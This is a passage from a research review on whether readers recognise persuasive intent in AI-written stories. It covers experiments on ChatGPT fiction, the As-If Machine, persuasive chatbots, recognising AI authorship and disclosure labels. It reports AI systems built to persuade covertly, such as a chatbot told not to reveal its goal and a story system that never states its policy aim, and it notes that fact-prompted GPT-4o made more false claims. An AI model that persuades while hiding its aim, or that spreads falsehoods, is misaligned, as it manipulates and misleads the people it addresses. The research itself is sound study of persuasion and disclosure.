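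Mire and colleagues applied their models to 6,140 stories and found that the broader category, justifying or challenging a belief, was the most common reason for telling a story, at 40%. Entertainment accounted for 10%. People wrote these stories on a discussion site, where argument is common, so the figures don't measure how often readers see persuasion in AI-written fiction.

Mire and colleagues also measured how well two people agreed when applying the categories. Two team members labelled 50 examples for each of ten kinds of reader response, including intent. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either of them used. If one person chooses "persuade" and "entertain" and the other only "persuade", the index is one half. Average agreement was 0.73, and the lowest for any kind of response was about 0.52. When they examined errors,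 they found several difficulties, including telling informational support from persuasion.

That agreement is between trained judges who followed written guidelines to sort short statements about the stories, rather than the stories themselves. A language model wrote the statements, which described what readers would probably think the author was doing. In separate surveys, 382 American adults rated how plausible such statements were for a given story. They rated the statement plausible at least 94% of the time, and somewhat or very likely at least 78% of the time. The researchers discarded the answers of people who accepted a deliberately implausible statement.

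Readers can accept a suggested purpose more easily than they can think of one. When a small group of people wrote their own statements about why the author had told a story, their statements scored only 0.37 for similarity to the model's, on an automatic measure of meaning where identical statements score 1. The wording may differ more than the ideas do, and readers can find several purposes plausible for one story. Still, high approval for a suggested purpose is poor evidence that readers would have thought of it themselves.

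### Questions that would settle the matter

A single-choice question can show which purpose stands out most to readers, but not whether "inspire" is a mistake, because "inspire" and "persuade" may both be right. If the woman picks "inspire", she may have missed the health service's aim, or she may have seen it and found "inspire" the kinder word.

Researchers could avoid the list by asking an open question, such as "What do you think this story was meant to do?" Two people who do not know what the prompt asked for would then decide whether each answer names a change in what readers believe or do. "It's to get us pensioners off the sofa" would count, and "a lovely, inspiring tale" would not. The question gives readers no hint, which matters if they only draw on their persuasion knowledge when something reminds them to. But readers may notice a purpose without mentioning it. The woman who called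 the story "a nice reflection on ageing" might have said it was also meant to get her walking if someone had asked her about that.

Separate rating scales would test how much these aims overlap. Readers would rate how far the story was meant to entertain, to prompt reflection, to inspire and to change what people do, and could give high scores on all four. If readers who give a high rating for inspiration also give one for changing behaviour, they are mostly using "inspire" to mean the same aim. If many rate a persuasive story high on inspiration but low on changing behaviour, they have missed its persuasive aim. Because the scales mention changing behaviour, they may also lead some readers to see persuasion where there is none. To detect this, the study would need to include stories without a persuasive aim.

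The best design would ask for a free answer first and present the scales afterwards. Readers who leave the persuasive aim out of their own answer but rate it high on the scale either noticed it without mentioning it or recognised it once prompted. A final question about what specifically the story was meant to get readers to do would help to identify those who merely agreed with a suggestion. All these questions should be about what the story was meant to do, with a separate item for what readers gained from it. The comparison stories should come from the same model and have similar characters and length, but be written with no instruction to persuade, and independent judges should check them for stray advice.

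Such a study would also need more readers than the one at Umeå. With 110 judgements of persuasive stories and 110 of others, a d′ of 0.32 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.68, so researchers could not rule out that readers were guessing. They would need about 300 judgements of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting skill that small. The real requirement would be higher, because this calculation treats every judgement as independent, and judgements by the same person or of the same story tend to resemble each other.

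## Experiments on whether AI-written stories change beliefs

The Umeå team asked readers what they had gained from a story, but few experiments have tested whether AI-written stories change beliefs. In one series of experiments, people read stories by ChatGPT, and in another, people wrote stories about their own lives with an AI's help. Much larger experiments on chatbots and AI explanations are useful for comparison, but most of their texts are not stories.

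### The same story from a person and from ChatGPT

Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, ran the first major test. They took human-written stories from earlier persuasion research and had ChatGPT (GPT-4) write its own versions from descriptions of the originals. In three preregistered experiments, they varied both who wrote the story and whom they named as its author, so some people read a ChatGPT story credited to a person and others read a person's story credited to an AI. This design let them separate readers' response to the text from their response to the named author.

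| What readers reported | AI-written compared with human-written | Labelled as AI compared with labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Lower in experiment 2, similar in 1 and 3 | Lower |
| Counterarguing | Lower in experiments 1 and 3, similar in 2 | Higher |
| Story-consistent beliefs | Generally similar | Lower |

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes two of the experiments, both of which used health stories of 200 to 500 words. In one, 348 people rated their support for a policy, and in the other, 386 people rated their intentions to act. If half of each sample read AI-written stories, a comparison of final scores would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. In Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis, the entire effect of a story on beliefs was about 0.35.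 So although the results were described as "similar", ChatGPT's versions could have been noticeably weaker or stronger than the originals without either experiment detecting it.

The results for counterarguing don't fit well with transportation theory, which holds that readers object less to a story when the plot absorbs them. In the second experiment, readers found ChatGPT's stories less absorbing than the human-written ones but objected to them no more. In the first and third, readers found the two kinds of story about equally absorbing but objected less to ChatGPT's. Something other than absorption must have kept objections down.

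Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's fluency and logical coherence make its stories believable, while its lack of creativity and lived experience may make them less engaging. If the widower in the walking story gave up for a month and then started again for no stated reason, a reader might question it. ChatGPT would probably have supplied a reason, leaving her nothing to question even if she cared little about the widower. *StoryScope* (2026), which compared human and AI fiction, found that AI stories have tighter chains of cause and effect and fewer loose ends.

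Another possible explanation is indifference, since objecting takes effort and a bored reader may not bother. A duller story may also give readers less reason to quarrel with its characters, as absorbed viewers of *The OC* may have done. The results of Chu and Liu's second experiment fit either explanation. Indifference explains the first and third less well, because readers of both versions were about equally absorbed.

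Fewer objections did not clearly make the AI-written stories more persuasive. According to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), a summary of the research, people generally rated these stories as persuasive as the human-written ones. The summary also describes ChatGPT's stories as less absorbing, but this held in only one of the three experiments.

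The author label affected readers more consistently than the text did. Labelling a story as AI-written made it less absorbing and less persuasive, and made readers counterargue more, whoever had actually written it. Chu and Liu assigned the labels at random, so this is good evidence that readers' beliefs about a story's author can change its effect. But the label gave no information about the story's purpose.

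### What has followed

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is now several generations old. The finding that its stories were sometimes less absorbing is the most likely to be out of date, since newer models may write more engaging fiction.

Most later comparisons of AI and human persuaders have used other kinds of text. Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Only Chu and Liu's experiments used stories. The others tested debates, chatbot conversations, propaganda and short policy or vaccination messages, and their results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to how AI-written and human-written stories would compare.

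Two studies of AI-written stories measured outcomes close to belief. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, stories that drew on people's experiences produced more respect and trust than stories made up mainly of opinions. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, readers felt 0.24 standard deviations less empathy for stories from a ChatGPT-written collection than for human-written ones. But when ChatGPT wrote a new story based on one the reader had told, readers felt 0.47 standard deviations more empathy for it than for a human-written story. Matching a story closely to its reader may therefore make up for the AI's weaknesses as a writer.

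### Writing about one's own life with an AI

The As-If Machine takes this matching further by making the reader the main character. Ashkinaze and colleagues published two experiments with it in October 2026, one on cuts to science funding and one on a cyberattack against satellites.

In the science funding experiment, a participant first fills in a form about her greatest health worry, her finances, how she unwinds and what she does on a typical Friday afternoon. Four AI agents, each with its own instructions, then work from her answers. The Initializer writes an opening in which she phones for a specialist appointment and learns that the wait is 14 months. The scheduler explains that the hospital has lost a federal training grant and now trains 40% fewer specialists. The Predictor forecasts how the delay would affect someone in her circumstances. The Storyteller combines the opening and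 the forecast into a plot that is not shown to her. She then continues the story herself, and when she pauses, the Autocompleter suggests the next few words. She can accept them with Tab or keep typing.

Participants wrote for six or seven minutes. Across both experiments, they accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions (17%) and therefore wrote much of each story themselves. The system contributed more by setting up the situation and steering what happened next than by supplying text.

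The researchers recruited 1,007 people for one experiment and 894 for the other, matching the American population on age, sex and political party, and randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group used the As-If Machine on the topic. Another read an expert-written text, either a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment or a scenario from a NATO workshop about life without satellites. The third used the same writing system for something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

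Afterwards everyone rated how close the risk felt, for example whether they could clearly imagine it affecting them personally. They also answered policy questions, such as what share of federal spending should go to medical research or whether they would vote against a candidate who cut satellite security. The table gives the As-If Machine's advantage over each other group in standard deviations.

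| Topic and outcome | Compared with the expert-written text | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding, policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be due to chance) |
| Satellite security, closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security, policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The expert-written texts did little to raise support for science funding. People who read about the girl with cancer were 0.07 standard deviations less supportive than people who had written about something unrelated, and readers of the satellite scenario were only 0.12 standard deviations more supportive than the corresponding group. The As-If Machine's advantage over these texts therefore doesn't show that it would be more persuasive than a good human-written story.

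On satellites, though, it also did much better than the unrelated writing. On a scale from 0 to 100, its users rated the importance of satellite security to them personally at 83 on average, compared with 72 among readers of the scenario and 69 among people who had written about something else.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that attitudes changed more on satellites than on science funding because people had less settled views about satellites. Over two years, American national news outlets ran 493 stories that mentioned "science funding" and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. Political ideology also explained more of the variation in attitudes to science funding than to satellites. In the science funding experiment, attitudes changed only among people who knew little about the subject, rising by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story. The explanation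 is plausible but untested, because the second experiment also used different questions and a different AI model.

### Personal relevance and absorption

Absorption in the story seems to have contributed little to the As-If Machine's advantage over the expert-written texts, although the machine's design follows published advice on how to absorb people in a story. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated this with a mediation model, which splits an effect into the possible routes by which it occurred. They pooled data from 1,265 people across both experiments and assumed that closeness comes before absorption.

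The As-If Machine raised closeness by 0.37 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of closeness was associated with attitudes 0.42 higher, so the route through closeness alone contributes about 0.15. A second route runs from closeness through absorption to attitudes. Each standard deviation of closeness was associated with 0.61 more absorption, and each standard deviation of absorption with attitudes 0.21 higher, so this route contributes 0.37 × 0.61 × 0.21, or about 0.05. The route through absorption alone was zero. Together, these routes accounted for 59% of the effect on attitudes.

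These figures describe correlations, and the researchers measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at the same time. Some questions also overlap. People who say that satellite security feels relevant to their lives (counted as closeness) will tend to say that it is important to them personally (counted as an attitude). This overlap probably makes the route through closeness look stronger than it is. Closeness still had the larger role in a model with no assumed order between closeness and absorption.

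A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. The story about the girl with cancer moved its readers more than the As-If Machine's users said their own stories had moved them, with averages of 4.57 and 4.02 on a seven-point scale. But the users, who wrote about themselves, were slightly more supportive of science funding than those readers.

This result narrows transportation theory but does not refute it, because more absorbed users of the As-If Machine did hold more supportive attitudes. However, a story can apparently also persuade by showing people that a problem concerns them. Moyer-Gusé's model similarly predicts that viewers who identify with a character in danger will feel more at risk themselves. When the character is the reader, the reader does not need to identify with anyone else. One participant wrote, "I realized that a lot of what I use works on these systems." A reader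 absorbed in someone else's story might not have learned this about their own life.

Objections did not prevent persuasion either. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive answers about what had not worked were complaints that the scenario was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." Such complaints were less common in the science funding experiment, where attitudes moved less. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not measure counterarguing directly, so it is unclear whether the people who complained were the ones whose attitudes changed.

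It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the AI, because the experiments did not separate the effects of personalisation, the opening scenario and the act of writing. The amount of AI text people accepted had no detectable relation to closeness or attitudes. According to *The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility*, people in an earlier experiment felt more susceptible to chlamydia after writing a scenario of how they caught it, without AI, than after reading a ready-made one. The AI's main contribution may be to give thousands of people a convincing starting point that suits their own lives.

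### Whether participants knew the purpose

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people to rate the system's ease of use, realism and personal fit, and how much control they had felt over the story. They did not ask what the story was for in any of their questions, including those in the supplement. They did ask what had been effective or ineffective at changing attitudes or making the topic feel relevant, but that wording reveals the aim, so the answers cannot show who had recognised it unprompted.

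Before they began, participants learned that the story would concern a delayed medical appointment. That is different from knowing that its designers hoped to increase support for science funding. According to its design principles, the system avoids a didactic tone to reduce counterarguing and "never states the policy argument directly." But in the opening, the scheduler blamed the delay on the lost grant, so participants had all the premises and could draw the policy conclusion themselves.

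Some writers noticed where the AI was pushing the plot. In the science funding experiment, 21% of the 133 substantive complaints were that the suggestions kept returning to the scenario. These writers may or may not have connected this with an attempt to change their politics.

The researchers acknowledge that someone else could use the system without telling people the scenario, or use it to make an invented risk feel personal. They argue that active writing lets people reject suggestions, which gives them some protection. That protection is limited, because rejecting a sentence leaves the opening in place, and people's sense of control over the story was unrelated to their attitudes afterwards.

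### Stories compared with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot told to use stories persuades people more than one told to use facts. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 British political issues. In each persuasive conversation, the model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. These included a prompt to use storytelling, a prompt to use facts and evidence, and a basic prompt with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

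The prompt to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. No other prompt, including the storytelling one, moved opinions more than 1.37 points further than the basic prompt. Prompts that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

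Many of the extra claims were false. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when its prompt asked for facts instead of tactics such as storytelling. A fact-checker could catch many of those errors but would find hardly anything to check in the story about the widower, even if it leaves an exaggerated impression of the benefits of walking.

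The experiment is a fair test of storytelling as a tactic in an argument, but a poor test of a story that stands alone. Participants had just rated their agreement with a political statement when the chatbot began arguing about it, so they could probably tell that it was trying to persuade them, whichever prompt it had been given. A story told in the middle of a debate loses any advantage it might have from seeming to be mere entertainment.

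On the seven questions about satellites, also scored from 0 to 100, users of the As-If Machine scored between 9 and 14 points higher than people who had written about something unrelated. That is close to the 10.60 points for factual conversations, but people's views on satellites were probably easier to change than their views on familiar political issues.

### Explanations that read smoothly

A coherent account may also make people less careful about whether a claim is true. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, using explanations in ordinary prose that they call "narrative", although the texts have no plot.

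In one experiment, 320 people each made 20 judgements, such as whether a secondary school student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters of them also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but their judgements were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested this was because reliance on the AI rose at least as much when its prediction was wrong as when it was right.

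The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further. Participants may have noticed the pressure and resisted it, or found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The plainest explanations produced the clearest increase, which is consistent with Chu and Liu's suggestion that coherence makes a text believable. But this result concerns predictions about strangers, and readers' beliefs about their own lives may be harder to change.

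### Strength or concealment

These experiments give little reason to think that AI-written stories are unusually persuasive. ChatGPT's stories did about as well as human-written ones, and in conversation, factual prompts did better than storytelling. The large effect on satellite attitudes came from a system that required people to write about themselves for several minutes. If stories pose a particular risk, it may be that they can persuade people who do not realise anyone is trying to persuade them.

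According to *StoryScope*, narrators explain the theme outright in 77% of AI-written stories, compared with 52% of human-written ones. Stating the theme should make a story easier to recognise as persuasion. But readers may take a stated moral for the author's reflection, and a prompt can forbid stating one, as the As-If Machine's prompt did.

An experiment could separate how persuasive a story is from how much it relies on concealing its aim by giving people either a story or an argument, with or without a disclosure of intent. Suppose that without disclosure an argument for walking raises ratings by 8 points and a story by 7, and that with the aim printed at the top these effects fall to 7 and 3. The story would persuade less in both conditions, but more than half of its effect would depend on readers not being told the aim. If both effects fell by only one point, concealment would matter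 little. Chu and Liu varied the named author, and Hackenburg and colleagues varied the chatbot's tactics, but neither team varied what people knew about the purpose.

Such an experiment would still miss people who avoid open appeals, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that they reach these people. But open argument may put people off less than this suggests. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could collect their payment after two turns of conversation but stayed for seven on average.

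It is also unclear how long the effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes only straight after the writing task. If their effect on satellite attitudes faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.67 standard deviations to about 0.25 within a month. It might fade more slowly because people had worked out the consequences for themselves, or faster because the card payments they had imagined failing would go through as usual.

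## Experiments on whether readers know an AI wrote a text, and what motives they ascribe to it

Experiments with short stories suggest that most readers cannot recognise AI fiction. If the woman with the newsletter knew that an AI had written the walking story, she might read it more warily and so discover the health service's aim. However, experiments with policy arguments suggest that people who believe an AI is the author may be less suspicious.

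### Telling AI fiction from human fiction

In *Bot or not*, a study at Villanova University in Pennsylvania, Sears and Weisberg (2026) gave 905 adults two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), participants were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, when guessing would give 50%. Participants did better if they said they knew AI systems well, but not if they said they knew literature well.

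If about half of the 905 people took part in each experiment, guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 39%. Many readers must have noticed a difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Another experiment by the same team suggests why. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Regardless of who wrote the story, the researchers told half the readers that it was by a person and the other half that it was by ChatGPT. Il Foglio reports that readers rated the AI-written stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Telling readers that the author was human added a further 3%. In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg says people assume that creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience. Readers who share that assumption and prefer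 the AI's story would guess that a person wrote it. This explanation is only plausible, because different people rated the stories and guessed who wrote them.

Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), a radio programme broadcast on 2 December, presented the results as a new study. Newspapers had covered the same experiments in August, so the programme does not count as a second confirmation.

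Professional translators, who read closely for a living, also struggled to identify AI-written stories. For *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) brought 69 of them together in Milan in December 2024 and gave each three printed stories in Italian. Alberto Moravia published one in 1954, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two. The translators knew only that anywhere from none to all three might be machine-written. They scored each story from 0 (human) to 10 (machine) and underlined the passages that influenced them.

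Farrell counted translators as successful if they scored Moravia's story below 5 and both ChatGPT stories above 5 for likelihood of being machine-written, with a gap of at least four points. Of the 68 who scored all three stories, 11 (16.2%) succeeded. Another nine made the opposite judgement just as firmly, rating Moravia's story as machine-written and both ChatGPT stories as human-written. On average, the translators thought Moravia's story (4.78) slightly more likely to be machine-written than one of the ChatGPT stories (4.22).

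Farrell argues that the 11 were using analytical skill, since guessing would produce that many successes only about 2.5% of the time. However, that calculation assumes that guessers considered any number of human stories, including none, equally likely. If they assumed at least one was human, the probability rises to about 13%. The argument is weakened further because, of the 20 translators who saw a sharp difference between Moravia and ChatGPT, 11 had it the right way round and nine had it reversed, which is about what chance would give.

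The most reliable clues were a monotonous sentence rhythm and contradictions in the plot. Some translators also noticed English habits in the Italian, such as possessives that an Italian writer would have left out. Correct grammar and emotional tone often misled them. Farrell suggests that those who took AI writing for human and human writing for AI may have done so because they preferred the AI's stories, which would be the same mistake the Villanova ratings suggest.

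Both teams used very few stories, so one unusual author could have swayed the results. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used 200. One hundred German students each had 50 minutes and up to 400 words to write the most entertaining story they could on a topic such as a creative saleswoman. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote on the same 100 topics. Another 380 people each read one story. They found the AI's stories as novel and entertaining as the students', but less absorbing. This difference was statistically linked to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns, which help readers take a character's point of view.

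This conflicts with the Villanova study, where readers found the AI's stories more absorbing. Appel and colleagues used a 2023 model and compared it with students writing under a time limit, so neither result settles how current AI fiction compares with good human fiction. But if readers find AI stories as novel and entertaining as human ones, they can't use those impressions to tell which stories an AI wrote.

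Stories contain clues to whether a human or an AI wrote them, even if readers don't use those clues. *StoryScope* trained software to separate human from AI fiction by narrative choices, such as how a plot is built. After the stories were edited to change their style, the software still scored 93.9% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

### Other texts and more experienced readers

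How well readers recognise AI writing varies with the kind of text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged who had written self-descriptions, such as those in online profiles, and were right 50 to 52% of the time. In a study of poetry, readers were right 46.6% of the time and preferred the AI's work. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people identified the source of short justifications for moral and other choices more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. In a public quiz by Lancaster University (2026), 64.8% of answers about text were correct across 7,066 attempts, but the people who chose to take it may have been unusually interested in AI.

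Using language models regularly seems to help readers recognise AI-written text more than training does. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, whereas people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the words that revealed it. This fits the Villanova finding about familiarity with AI. Recognition may therefore improve as more people use these systems, unless newer models stop producing the patterns that readers have learned to spot.

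### How a belief about authorship changes suspicion

None of these experiments shows what readers conclude about an author's motives. The most relevant evidence comes from *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), which reports four preregistered studies with 2,061 people in total. The texts were policy arguments, not stories.

Each participant read a message that contradicted their own position, such as a case against vaccination for someone in favour of vaccines. The researchers prepared the messages themselves and used the same ones for both groups, but told one group that the message came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people believed about the source.

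*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes a series of studies in which people were more receptive to opposing arguments when they thought the source was an AI. The first two studies found this greater openness. In the third, people were also more willing to share the arguments and look for more information about them, and in the fourth they felt less hostile towards the other side. People can be open to an argument without accepting it, so these results do not show that the AI label changed anyone's position on vaccines.

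Lu and colleagues attribute the greater openness to participants seeing the AI as less biased than a person, more informative and less intent on persuading them. Tormala told Walsh that all three perceptions made people more willing to engage with the arguments. Their effects are hard to separate, because a source that seems unbiased will usually also seem uninterested in persuading, and the researchers randomised only the label. The studies are good evidence that an AI label lowers perceived persuasive intent, but weaker evidence of how much that perception alone contributes to openness.

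Recognising that an AI wrote a text may make hidden persuasion harder to notice. Suppose the woman correctly recognises that an AI wrote a column in her newsletter in favour of daily walks. She may reason that a machine has no interest in whether she walks, and so read the column as neutral information. But the health service that wrote the prompt does want her to walk. In terms of the persuasion knowledge model, she has considered the motives of the program that produced the text but not those of the organisation that commissioned it.

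Participants in these studies responded to what the researchers told them about the source. Readers who work out for themselves that a text is AI-written may be reading more critically, or may know enough about AI to realise that people can instruct it to persuade. Recognising AI writing unaided could therefore have a smaller effect, or even the opposite one.

### Why the same label makes readers object to stories

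With stories, an AI label appears to have the opposite effect, since Chu and Liu found that it made readers counterargue more. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because objecting to a text is different from suspecting its purpose. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes between contesting a message's content, its source and its tactics. A reader who learns that an AI wrote about the widower may object to the source, because a program has never lost a wife, without wondering why the story is in her newsletter.

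Dislike of machine-made art would produce complaints like these. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes research in which over 27,000 participants rated poems and stories lower when they believed a computer program had written them. The researchers changed only the stated author, not the text. In University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Justin Berg, one of the researchers, says his team tried changing a story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration. Nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty, which was associated with a sense that the writing was less authentic.

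Personal stories show the same pattern. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences*, readers empathised more with human-written stories than with AI-written ones, and the gap widened to 0.60 standard deviations when they knew whether a human or an AI had written them. That knowledge also removed the advantage that stories ChatGPT had based on readers' own experiences held over human-written ones.

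Dislike of AI explains why readers respond worse to stories labelled as AI-written even when the stories have no message. If so, people who like AI should mind the label less. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that in the Villanova study, people with a more favourable view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-written. But a reader can enjoy a story less without arguing with it, so dislike doesn't fully account for the extra objections. Readers may also object more because they are less absorbed in the story, as transportation theory would predict.

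An AI label's effect also depends on whether a text is fiction or argument, though it varies within fiction too. Appel and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Messingschlager and Appel, in which the label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present day but had a smaller effect on science fiction. This suggests that the label does most damage where readers expect the author to draw on human experience. Experiments on political appeals by Robb Willer and colleagues, which Walsh also describes, are consistent with this. Readers did not know who had written the appeals, but they attributed the persuasiveness of the human-written ones to narrative and personal experience, and that of the AI-written ones to logic and clearly presented facts. An AI label therefore takes away much of what makes a story convincing but leaves an argument's main strengths in place.

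How neutral an AI seems depends on whom readers compare it with. In the studies by Lu and colleagues, the alternative was a person arguing for the other side, whom many people assume to be biased and out to win. Readers are much less suspicious of a person who writes a short story. Viewers of the teen drama *The OC*, for example, saw little persuasive intent in it, so believing that its author was neutral could hardly have made them much less suspicious.

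These explanations are compatible, and together they account for the conflict better than any one alone. An AI label probably makes a source seem both less authentic and less partisan. People care more about partisanship than authenticity in a policy dispute, and the reverse in a story about grief. This combined explanation is untested because the two teams used different topics, outcomes and kinds of text. It also doesn't rule out that an AI label makes readers object more to a story while noticing its purpose less.

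### Testing authorship and intent together

A test of whether readers recognise AI authorship cannot replace a test of whether they recognise persuasive intent, for three reasons. Monotonous sentences and stray possessives helped Farrell's translators identify ChatGPT, but they would not have helped them work out what its user wanted. All 200 stories in *I, ChatGPT* came from a request to entertain, so a reader could have identified the author of every one without learning how to detect persuasion. In the studies by Lu and colleagues, changing the stated author changed how much persuasive intent people saw in the same text.

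A test of whether readers recognise both AI authorship and persuasive intent would need AI-written and human-written stories, each with and without an instruction to persuade. Readers would first say what the story was meant to do, and only then who or what had written it, because a question about AI might change their view of the story's purpose. Two studies of other texts have paired a question about the source with a second question, but neither asked about the author's aim. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to rate news articles separately on whether a machine had written them and whether they were fake. *A moral Turing test* asked people to identify the source of a justification and to say whether they agreed with it.

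The table shows invented results for 400 readers, 100 for each kind of story.

| Kind of story | Said an AI wrote it | Said it was meant to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, told to persuade | 80 | 20 |
| AI-written, no persuasive aim | 80 | 20 |
| Human-written, asked to persuade | 20 | 40 |
| Human-written, no persuasive aim | 20 | 10 |

These readers identify authorship correctly 80% of the time (d′ = 1.68). They also have some skill at recognising persuasive intent in human-written stories (d′ = 1.03), but their d′ for intent in AI-written stories is zero, because they see persuasion equally often whether or not it is there. If a study asked them only about authorship, they would seem well equipped to deal with AI persuasion.

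Such a table could not show that recognising the AI had caused readers to miss its instructions, because the aims of the AI-written stories might be harder to detect. Comparing readers who spotted the AI with readers who did not would also be misleading, because the first group would probably know more about AI and might detect the stories' aims for that reason. To isolate the effect of believing that an AI is the author, researchers would have to assign the labels "written by AI" and "written by a person" at random, as Lu and colleagues did.

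The same experiment could test the explanations for the conflict by presenting each message both as a story and as an argument, and sorting readers' objections by whether they concern the content, the author or the tactics. If readers assume AI is neutral, the AI label should make them less likely to see persuasive intent, especially in arguments they disagree with. If they dislike machine-made art, the label should lead to more complaints about the story's author but barely change their answers about its purpose.

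## Experiments on disclosure: naming the AI and naming the purpose

The newsletter could print a notice above the walking story saying that an AI wrote it, or that the health service wants its readers to walk more. Researchers have tested both kinds of notice, mostly on policy messages, chatbots and shopping assistants. AI labels usually made little difference to persuasion, while stating the purpose roughly halved the effect of one chatbot.

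### AI labels on policy messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed each of 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

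Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no reliable difference to that increase. The increase was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than about a fifth. Readers also judged the message equally accurate and were equally willing to share it, regardless of labelling.

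Among readers who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. The label therefore gave many readers new information, so its lack of effect can't be because everyone had already guessed.

However, the word "expert" may have made up for any distrust of AI, and a plainer label might do more harm. Older participants responded about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. That matters for a newsletter with retired readers, but age was one of five characteristics the researchers checked, and they compared the AI label with a human expert label, not with no label.

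Earlier studies had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which people rated an adviser as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

Labels have had clearer effects on pictures. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and an AI label removes that evidence, whereas the facts in an argument may be true whoever wrote it. By this reasoning, an AI label should matter more for a story that readers believe is a real person's account than for one they know is fiction.

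### One chatbot and three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr directly compared an AI label with an intent disclosure. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to require that chatbot users know they are talking to an AI. Each of the 1,500 participants discussed one of 60 British policy proposals, chosen because a chatbot had shifted opinion on them in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. The researchers presented the conversation, which lasted two to six rounds, as outreach by a campaign for the policy.

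One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that the conversation partner was a chatbot. This group had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the label throughout the chat.

The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order not to reveal its goal. It also explained that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinion. This group's banner included the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it could not adapt to the notice.

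| Notice | People | Rise in support (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08). Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26).

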